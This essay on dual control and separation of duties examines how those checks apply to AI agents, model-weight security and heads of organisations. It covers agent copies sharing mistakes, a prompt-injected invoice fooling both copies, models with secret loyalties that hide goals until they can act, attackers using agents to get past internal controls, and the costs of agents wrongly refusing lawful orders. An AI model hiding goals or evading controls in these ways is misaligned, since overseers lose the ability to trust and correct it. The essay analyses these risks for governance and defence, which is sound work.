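Suppose one agent reads an invoice and enters the payment, and another reads the same invoice and approves it. They handle 2,000 invoices a day, and each misreads 1% of them. If their mistakes were independent, both would misread the same invoice only 0.01% of the time, or about once every five days. But if the agents are copies of one model, they were trained on the same data and will tend to misread the same invoices. If the second copy repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes (an invented figure), then 0.6% of payments are wrong, or 12 a day.

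Human approvers can also all make the same mistake. Citibank's three approvers misunderstood the loan software in the same way, and Bybit's signers all trusted the same false display. Two copies of a model are an extreme case because they may have nearly everything in common. A criminal who hides misleading instructions in an invoice could well fool both copies.

A checker from another developer should make fewer of the same mistakes, though perhaps not as few as the bank hopes, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. The Asian Banker reports that the FSB has a related worry about the whole financial system, warning that banks that rely on shared models and data, and on a few providers, could behave alike and amplify a downturn.

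Giving the checker different information is probably more useful than giving it a different model. Ordinary software can compare the account number on a payment with a list of accounts that staff have confirmed with suppliers by phone. It doesn't have to interpret the invoice, so instructions hidden there can't affect it. A second program can compare the amount with the purchase order. These checks are routine and cheap to run, and they leave people more time to review the payments that don't match.

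Two agents don't necessarily divide authority, even if they never make the same mistake. Suppose Hannah, a payments officer, tells an agent to enter an £80,000 payment and then approves it herself. Ordinary maker-checker software releases the money because the entry and the approval come from different user IDs, even though Hannah made both decisions.

The bank can close this gap by recording who gave the agent its instructions and barring that person from approving the result. The OCC's framework suggests a useful starting point, which is to document who or what may invoke an agent and which systems it can reach. The bank also has to apply the rule to agents that start other agents. If an agent prepares a payment and a sub-agent it created approves it, the bank has no independent checker. The FSB's draft would give sub-agents only the permissions they need, and a sub-agent rarely needs the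 right to approve its creator's payments.

An administrator who can rewrite both agents' instructions is a bigger problem, because he can make one enter a false payment and the other approve it. Ross Anderson described an earlier version of this problem, in which an administrator creates two fictitious users. Adding more agents doesn't help if the same person controls them all. To separate the duties properly, the bank would have one team run the agent that enters payments and another run the agent that approves them, and neither team could change the other's agent. Changes to either agent could then go through privileged-access management.

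Outsiders may try to exploit the same weakness. A British industry group that prepares banks for disruption added a scenario of this kind to its 2026 library. In it, an attacker uses AI agents to get past a firm's internal controls and create staff accounts, then uses those accounts for theft and fraud. Software that counts accounts would treat each one as another employee.

### Two-person access to model weights

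AI companies also apply dual control to their own staff to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions. The developer can't recall a stolen copy, so, like a cryptocurrency exchange, it has to prevent the theft.

RAND, an American research institute, set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the attackers a company should be able to stop, from amateurs at the first to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at the fifth. The third level adds insiders and criminal gangs. RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who may use the weights. Companies can use these levels as targets, but a company can announce a target without anyone confirming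 that it has met it.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in May 2025 that it had applied stricter protections to a new model, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how quickly data could leave the systems that held them. The speed limit helps when the approval fails. If the weights take up one terabyte and only one megabyte a second can leave, a thief needs about 12 days to copy them, which gives the company a fair chance to notice.

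The security standard behind these measures did not cover the threat from sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic had excluded that same month. Banks mostly use dual control against their own staff, but two-person approval is useful even when a standard excludes sophisticated insiders, because it helps against an outsider who has stolen one employee's login and an employee who is tempted but not especially skilled. It is weaker against a researcher who needs the weights for her job, because her colleague approves the request, not what she does with the weights afterwards.

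Anthropic's announcement described controls as already in use, which makes it better evidence than a promise, but it was still the company's own account. In its own reports to Congress, the NSA claimed more progress than inspectors later found. To check a two-person rule on weights, an outside inspector would want to compare the access log with the approvals, list every copy of the weights, and try to open one with a single approval.

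The rule applies to researchers and engineers, while the company's leaders choose the approvers and can change the rule. A bank's managers decide how large a payment an agent can make without approval, and they can raise that limit. In both cases an owner restrains a subordinate, human or machine, and neither rule requires the subordinate to refuse an order from the owner.

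## Controls on employees, controls on the person in charge, and AI that checks authority

A bank owner who makes his tellers work in pairs is protecting his own money. If the second teller costs him £30,000 a year and prevents £50,000 a year in theft, he comes out £20,000 ahead, and he can still go into the vault alone. Suppose a new rule lets him open the vault only together with a director who doesn't depend on him. Most of the money inside belongs to depositors, so they get most of the benefit, while he loses the freedom to go in alone. He has little reason to accept the rule unless somebody compels him or gives him something in return.

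An AI that answers to institutions would act on lawful, properly authorised instructions and refuse others, even from the person who controls it. Because it would restrain the person in charge, the rules that already bind directors and chief executives are a closer precedent than dual control for bank tellers or the limits banks put on their AI agents.

### Management override

Managers can override ordinary controls by falsifying records themselves or having employees do it. The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the American auditing standard on fraud, warns that the controls may still appear to work.

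Suppose a finance director is £10 million short of her profit target on 31 December. She tells an accountant to record a £10 million sale that the company hopes to make in February. The accountant enters it, his supervisor approves it, and the software logs two different user IDs. The company has followed its maker-checker procedure, but both employees were following the director's orders.

Auditors must therefore look for override in every audit, including at companies whose controls seem sound. They test entries in the ledger, and the standard lists warning signs such as round numbers, seldom-used accounts, late entries with little explanation, and entries by people who don't normally make them. A search of 40,000 entries might turn up 30 with such signs, and the auditor would ask for the order and delivery note behind each. Auditors also compare last year's estimates with what happened.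 If managers predicted that 2% of customers wouldn't pay and the figure was 5%, they may have been overstating profits. When the company makes a large, unusual deal, auditors must find out the business reason for it.

The search is useless if the finance director supplies the list of entries and omits her own. An auditor can guard against that by checking that the opening balances plus all the listed entries produce the closing balances. According to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025), inspectors commonly find that auditors haven't tested whether the list is complete. Some also haven't tested any of the entries that met their own criteria for fraud.

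Under the standard, whom the auditor tells about a fraud depends on the rank of the person who committed it. The auditor reports a petty theft by a junior employee to an appropriate level of management. The auditor must report fraud by senior managers directly to the audit committee, a group of board members who oversee the accounts, before issuing the audit report. In some circumstances the auditor must also tell the SEC. But auditors can't dismiss anyone or stop a payment, and they rarely authenticate documents, so a forged approval may well get past them. These protections are modest given how much more executives steal than their subordinates in ACFE's survey.

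### FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 owing its customers about $8 billion that it didn't have. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned most of Alameda Research, a firm that traded on the exchange.

When an ordinary customer traded with borrowed money and lost too much, FTX's software automatically sold his holdings before he could owe more than he had put up. Alameda's account was exempt, and it had a credit line of $65 billion. Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX and wrote much of its software, testified that Bankman-Fried had told him to give Alameda these privileges. Many customers had also sent dollars to Alameda's bank accounts. Alameda spent customers' money on investments, loans to insiders and repayments to its own lenders.

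FTX had a rudimentary maker-checker procedure. John Ray, the restructuring specialist who replaced Bankman-Fried, told the bankruptcy court that employees requested payments in an online chat and supervisors approved them with emojis. He wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Many companies in the group had never held a board meeting.

Better controls on the staff would have made little difference to Alameda's borrowing. If FTX had required two engineers to approve every software change, Bankman-Fried could have told two engineers to approve the change that allowed the borrowing. FTX needed someone who could see Alameda's account and refuse him without losing their job. QuadrigaCX had nobody who could check Gerald Cotten in this way either.

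FTX's investors could have insisted on such a person. They put in nearly $2 billion, but press reports after the collapse found that none of them had a seat on its main board. FTX also owned LedgerX, a small American derivatives exchange it had bought in 2021. The CFTC required LedgerX to keep customers' money separate, and the agency's chairman told the Senate in December 2022 that the money was still there. That rule is a plausible reason LedgerX fared differently from the rest of FTX, although LedgerX had also built its systems before FTX bought it. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

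### Rules that bind directors

In the European Union, a bank can get a licence only if at least two people effectively direct its business. This condition is in Article 13 of the Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, and it was also in the EU's first banking directive in 1977. Germany had added it to its own banking law in 1976, after currency losses brought down the Cologne bank Herstatt in 1974. The founder of a new bank accepts a colleague of equal standing because he can't get a licence otherwise. However, the rule doesn't require both people to sign every payment, and it can't ensure that the second will challenge the first.

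German company law goes further on signatures. If a company has several directors, they can commit it only by acting together, unless its articles of association provide otherwise. Many companies relax this so that any two directors are enough. In Switzerland, by contrast, each board member of a company limited by shares can sign alone unless the company decides otherwise. If the company chooses to require two joint signatures and enters this in the commercial register, outsiders have to respect it.

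Suppose Urs and Brigitte run a Swiss machinery company with joint signature by two, and Urs alone signs a contract to buy a warehouse for 2 million francs. The seller can look up the company in the register and see that one signature isn't enough. Unless Brigitte also agrees, he may find that he has no contract, so he has his own reason to ask for her signature. People who want to do business with Urs therefore enforce the rule themselves, and nobody has to inspect the company or fine it.

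The rule may also benefit Urs and Brigitte. It protects each of them from the other's rash promises, and a lender might offer better terms. If joint signature reduced the interest rate on a 5 million franc loan from 7% to 6% (invented figures), the company would save 50,000 francs a year.

How well a second signature works as a check depends on who can dismiss the second signatory. The owners of a German GmbH, the usual form for smaller companies, can generally give its directors instructions and remove them at any time. An owner who is also a director could replace a colleague who won't sign, or change the articles so that he can sign alone. In an AG, the form most large listed German companies use, only the supervisory board can remove a director early, and only for a good reason, so a director can refuse the biggest shareholder with much less risk of dismissal.

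Audit committees took longer to become compulsory. The SEC recommended them in 1940 after the McKesson and Robbins fraud, and the New York Stock Exchange required them from 1978. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then barred American exchanges from listing most companies without a fully independent audit committee. The committee, not the chief executive, hires and pays the outside auditor, and it must give employees a way to complain confidentially about the accounts.

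| Rule | Who imposed it | What the bound party gets |
|---|---|---|
| Two people direct a bank | EU and national legislators | A banking licence |
| Joint signature in Germany | Legislators, unless the owners opt out | Protection from fellow directors, and possibly easier credit |
| Joint signature in Switzerland | The company itself, through the register | The same |
| Independent audit committee | The stock exchange, then Congress | A listing, and so access to investors |

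These people accepted a limit on their own power in exchange for something others controlled. A chief executive who wants no audit committee can keep the company private, but will then have to raise money outside the public stock markets.

### Two proposals for AI

In *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. They mean agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer, which they thought AI companies might build sooner than most people expected. They call agents that would carry out illegal orders "AI henchmen". They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as people's, and to require that high-stakes agents be designed to fulfill those duties.

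O'Keefe and colleagues say that current models can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. A future agent could look up the relevant law, follow changes to it, and consult a lawyer in a hard case. Lawyers who considered this earlier mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate a few laws into code, which O'Keefe and colleagues think is out of date.

A simpler approach would be to hold whoever uses an agent liable for the harm it does. The article supports that too, but notes that legal immunities often protect officials and the state. It therefore considers the agent's design most important in government. Today, an official who wants something illegal done has to find employees willing to do it, and some will refuse, resign or tell a newspaper. If agents without legal constraints replaced most of those employees, the official would no longer face that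 obstacle.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the same premise that even a dictator depends on other people, such as soldiers and civil servants. The report warns that sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace these people, which would let a very small group seize power even in an established democracy.

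That loyalty can arise without an obvious plot. In one of the report's scenarios, a government hurries to buy military robots as tension with a rival grows. The robots learn to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so they sometimes obey him when his orders are illegal. The report also covers secret loyalties, where a system behaves well in tests and serves one person later. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

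Besides refusal of illegal orders, Forethought recommends that independent groups test whether systems keep to their published rules, that auditors look for secret loyalties in the models and their training data, and that security measures be effective against a company's own senior executives. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure nobody directs enough of it to stage a coup. These measures spread control among people, which helps if one model's training turns out to be faulty.

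### One order from the head of an agency

Suppose Victor Hale runs a national benefits agency that uses AI agents for most of its casework. He tells one of them to suspend payments to 3,000 people on a list today, and to record the reason as suspected fraud. The people on the list signed a petition calling for his resignation. An agent built to check authority might handle the order like this:

1. It confirms that Hale sent the order, using his login and a second device. The order is genuine.
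2. It looks up what he may do. The law lets the head of the agency suspend payments for suspected fraud.
3. It checks the procedure. The law requires evidence about each person and 14 days' written notice, and Hale has provided neither.
4. It looks at the purpose. The list is headed "petition signatories", and the constitution forbids officials to punish people for criticising them.
5. It declines, gives the legal reasons, and offers to open a case against anyone for whom Hale has evidence. It records the order and its refusal in a log that Hale can't edit.

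A system that stopped after the first step would have suspended the payments, just as the New York Fed acted on "fully authenticated" orders from Bangladesh Bank. The missing evidence and notice would be enough for a law-following agent to refuse, even without the heading on the list.

Forethought is concerned with what happened before Hale gave the order. If he had been able to get the agent trained to put his instructions first, it would have confirmed his identity and suspended the payments. To prevent this, someone he can't dismiss would have to control and inspect the agent's instructions.

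Hale could also divide the list into 30 batches of 100, remove the heading, attach false fraud reports and send the notices. Every check would then pass unless the agent could compare the reports with the original case files. The agent would be in much the same position as Bybit's signers, who approved a false transaction based on what their screens showed.

### Whether outsiders could demand it

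The history of these controls is somewhat encouraging. A bank accepts a second director to get its licence, and the seller of a Swiss warehouse insists on a second signature to protect himself. Outsiders could make similar demands about AI. A bank could refuse payment instructions from a company's agent unless the agent enforced the company's registered signature rule. A legislature could fund agents for Hale's agency on condition that he can't change their instructions alone. O'Keefe and colleagues say that several leading developers already instruct their agents to follow the law, so such demands would not be entirely new to them.

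Developers could also make demands in their contracts with governments. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that he couldn't unilaterally remove terms of service that the developer enforces technically, or oversight by another part of government.

Leaders might even accept the limit for their own sake. A president who expects an opponent to win the next election may prefer agents that refuse illegal orders from either of them. Forethought makes a similar point about people who don't yet know who will hold power. The argument is much weaker for a leader who already has a large advantage and doesn't intend to leave office.

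### Where the comparison breaks down

A head of state needs no licence to govern and doesn't buy insurance. Courts and the legislature can restrain him, but slowly, and he may control the officials who would carry out their decisions. Inspectors general are the closest thing US federal agencies have to internal auditors. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. In September, a federal judge found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Congress could use both funding and law to insist on a two-person rule at the NSA, but years later the agency still hadn't properly implemented it.

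The government can also use its bargaining power to reduce outside restraints. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June to speed up the use of AI in national security. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memo's central demand is that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that breaks this condition can lose its contract. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) adds that agency heads are to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to the administration's policy.

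A developer that wants to sell to the military must therefore be unable to switch its system off. That rules out the kind of technically enforced contract that Forethought hoped a leader couldn't remove, at least where enforcing it means stopping the system. The same clause is also protective, because it would forbid a company's chief executive from adding a secret loyalty to a military system through an update.

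An owner can retrain or replace an AI far more easily than a workforce. A finance chief who sacked 40 accountants for refusing to falsify the books would leave 40 aggrieved witnesses, but if 40 copies of one agent refused, he might need only to edit one set of instructions, and the old version wouldn't report him. To prevent this, the agency or company would have to apply dual control to the instructions, with at least one key held by someone outside the leader's control. That person would also need a way to verify that the running agent is the approved one. Otherwise Hale could leave the inspected agent in place and send his orders to another.

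It is also harder to check whether an order is legal than whether a payment has two approvals. The approvals are usually a question of fact, but lawyers can honestly disagree about the law. Suppose Hale's agency receives 10,000 significant orders a year, 10 of them illegal. The agent refuses 9 of those 10, but it also wrongly refuses 1% of the lawful orders, or about 100. About 92% of its 109 refusals are then mistakes, and officials would soon ask for a version that refuses less.

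That is a problem only if a refusal is final. An agency lawyer could review 109 orders at about two a week, and most of the 100 mistakes would cause a delay of a day or so. The delay would be serious in a flood or a war, so the agency might want an emergency override like a hospital's break-glass access. But Hale could call anything an emergency, so a sensible agency would allow the override only when the law is genuinely in doubt, and never for an order like the one against the petitioners.

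### Objections to AI that overrules officials

Some people object to any machine refusing an elected leader. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question an agency head, but neither voters nor Congress can do much about a model that a private company trained. NSPM-11 promises to build a lasting American advantage in AI "while safeguarding the constitutional chain of command". In the objectors' view, an officer whose software refuses a request during an operation has lost authority to the company that wrote the software.

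The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows that the fear has a practical basis. The Council on Foreign Relations traces the dispute to two limits in Anthropic's contract, which barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to drop the limits. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the memorandum's clause on vendors suggests that the White House wants to give companies less room to interrupt or alter their services.

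Law-following AI would be less open to this objection than Anthropic's terms. A company wrote the two limits in those terms, and they could forbid things the law allows. An agent that refused only illegal orders would in principle be available for every lawful purpose, which is what the Pentagon asked for. For the same reason, O'Keefe and colleagues argue that aligning AI with the law is more legitimate than aligning it with somebody's values. People can change the law through elections and argue about it in court, whereas a developer can rewrite its model's values in private.

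The reply leaves open who decides what is lawful. If the government's lawyers always decide, the agent will carry out any order they're willing to defend. If the developer decides, the critics are right about where the power has gone. A court would be the most natural authority, and an agent could wait for a ruling on Hale's petition list with little harm to anyone except Hale. But courts can't rule on thousands of orders a year, so somebody less independent would decide most of them.

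A second reply is that an agent doesn't take command by refusing an order. An agent that declines to suspend 3,000 payments can't suspend others instead, and Hale could still ask a human official to do it, who would then be personally responsible. Refusal by a civil servant works the same way now. But if agents did nearly all the agency's work, there might be no human official left who knew how to do it, and a refusal would amount to a veto. The reply would be more convincing if the agency kept some staff who could do the work. Those staff would also be a safeguard if Hale found agents that obeyed him.

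### The White House accord and the Illinois audit law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and describes four layers of controls:

- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended
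- an internal team that checks that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord's design resembles that of Sarbanes-Oxley. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* compares it to the independent testing that banks and public companies already have, on the principle that managers shouldn't be the only judges of their own controls. But the accord doesn't name auditors, specify what they must test, or create penalties, and no agency supervises it.

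Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, says the pact mostly records what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do. That criticism is a little harsh, since The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a closing sentence in which the companies say they are "committed to doing this". Still, a company that abandoned this commitment would not be breaking a law.

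CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on 3 December that the companies had since agreed to set up the internal team and hire the outside auditor by the end of the year. The commitment on the board committee, the layer closest to the people in charge, is the vaguest, since the companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027.

Even a diligent committee might not restrain a chief executive much. The accord mainly concerns models that help with cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, or that hack into systems their developers didn't mean them to reach. An auditor could interpret "alignment" broadly and ask whether one executive can change a model's instructions alone, but none of the four layers requires an auditor to ask. At some companies, the directors also depend for their seats on the person they would be checking. Mark Zuckerberg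 controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace a committee member who displeases him, much as the owner of a GmbH can replace a director.

Illinois has gone further by making its audit compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and the audits start in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act is the first American state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor.

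The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, covers developers of the most powerful models with revenue above $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and undergo an audit. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must assess the internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry them out. The company then publishes the report with redactions.

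This may give outsiders a way to constrain a company's top executives. If a company's framework said that no executive acting alone could change a frontier model's instructions, the auditor would have to check that the company followed the rule, and the company would break the law if it made a materially false claim that it did. The framework must also explain how the company protects unreleased model weights from tampering by insiders, who could include the chief executive.

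But the company writes its own framework, so it could leave such a rule out or delete it later, although it would have to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The definition of catastrophic risk is also a poor fit for abuse by leaders. It covers help with weapons of mass destruction, models that evade control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A crime that an agent commits under the close supervision of the executive who ordered it would seem to fall outside that last category. The act also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so it does little about a federal version of Hale, who would insist that his order was lawful.

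The penalties are small as well. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of a year's sales. A critical audit report could cost the company more if customers, insurers or lenders began to ask for a clean one, but neither the accord nor the Illinois act requires them to.
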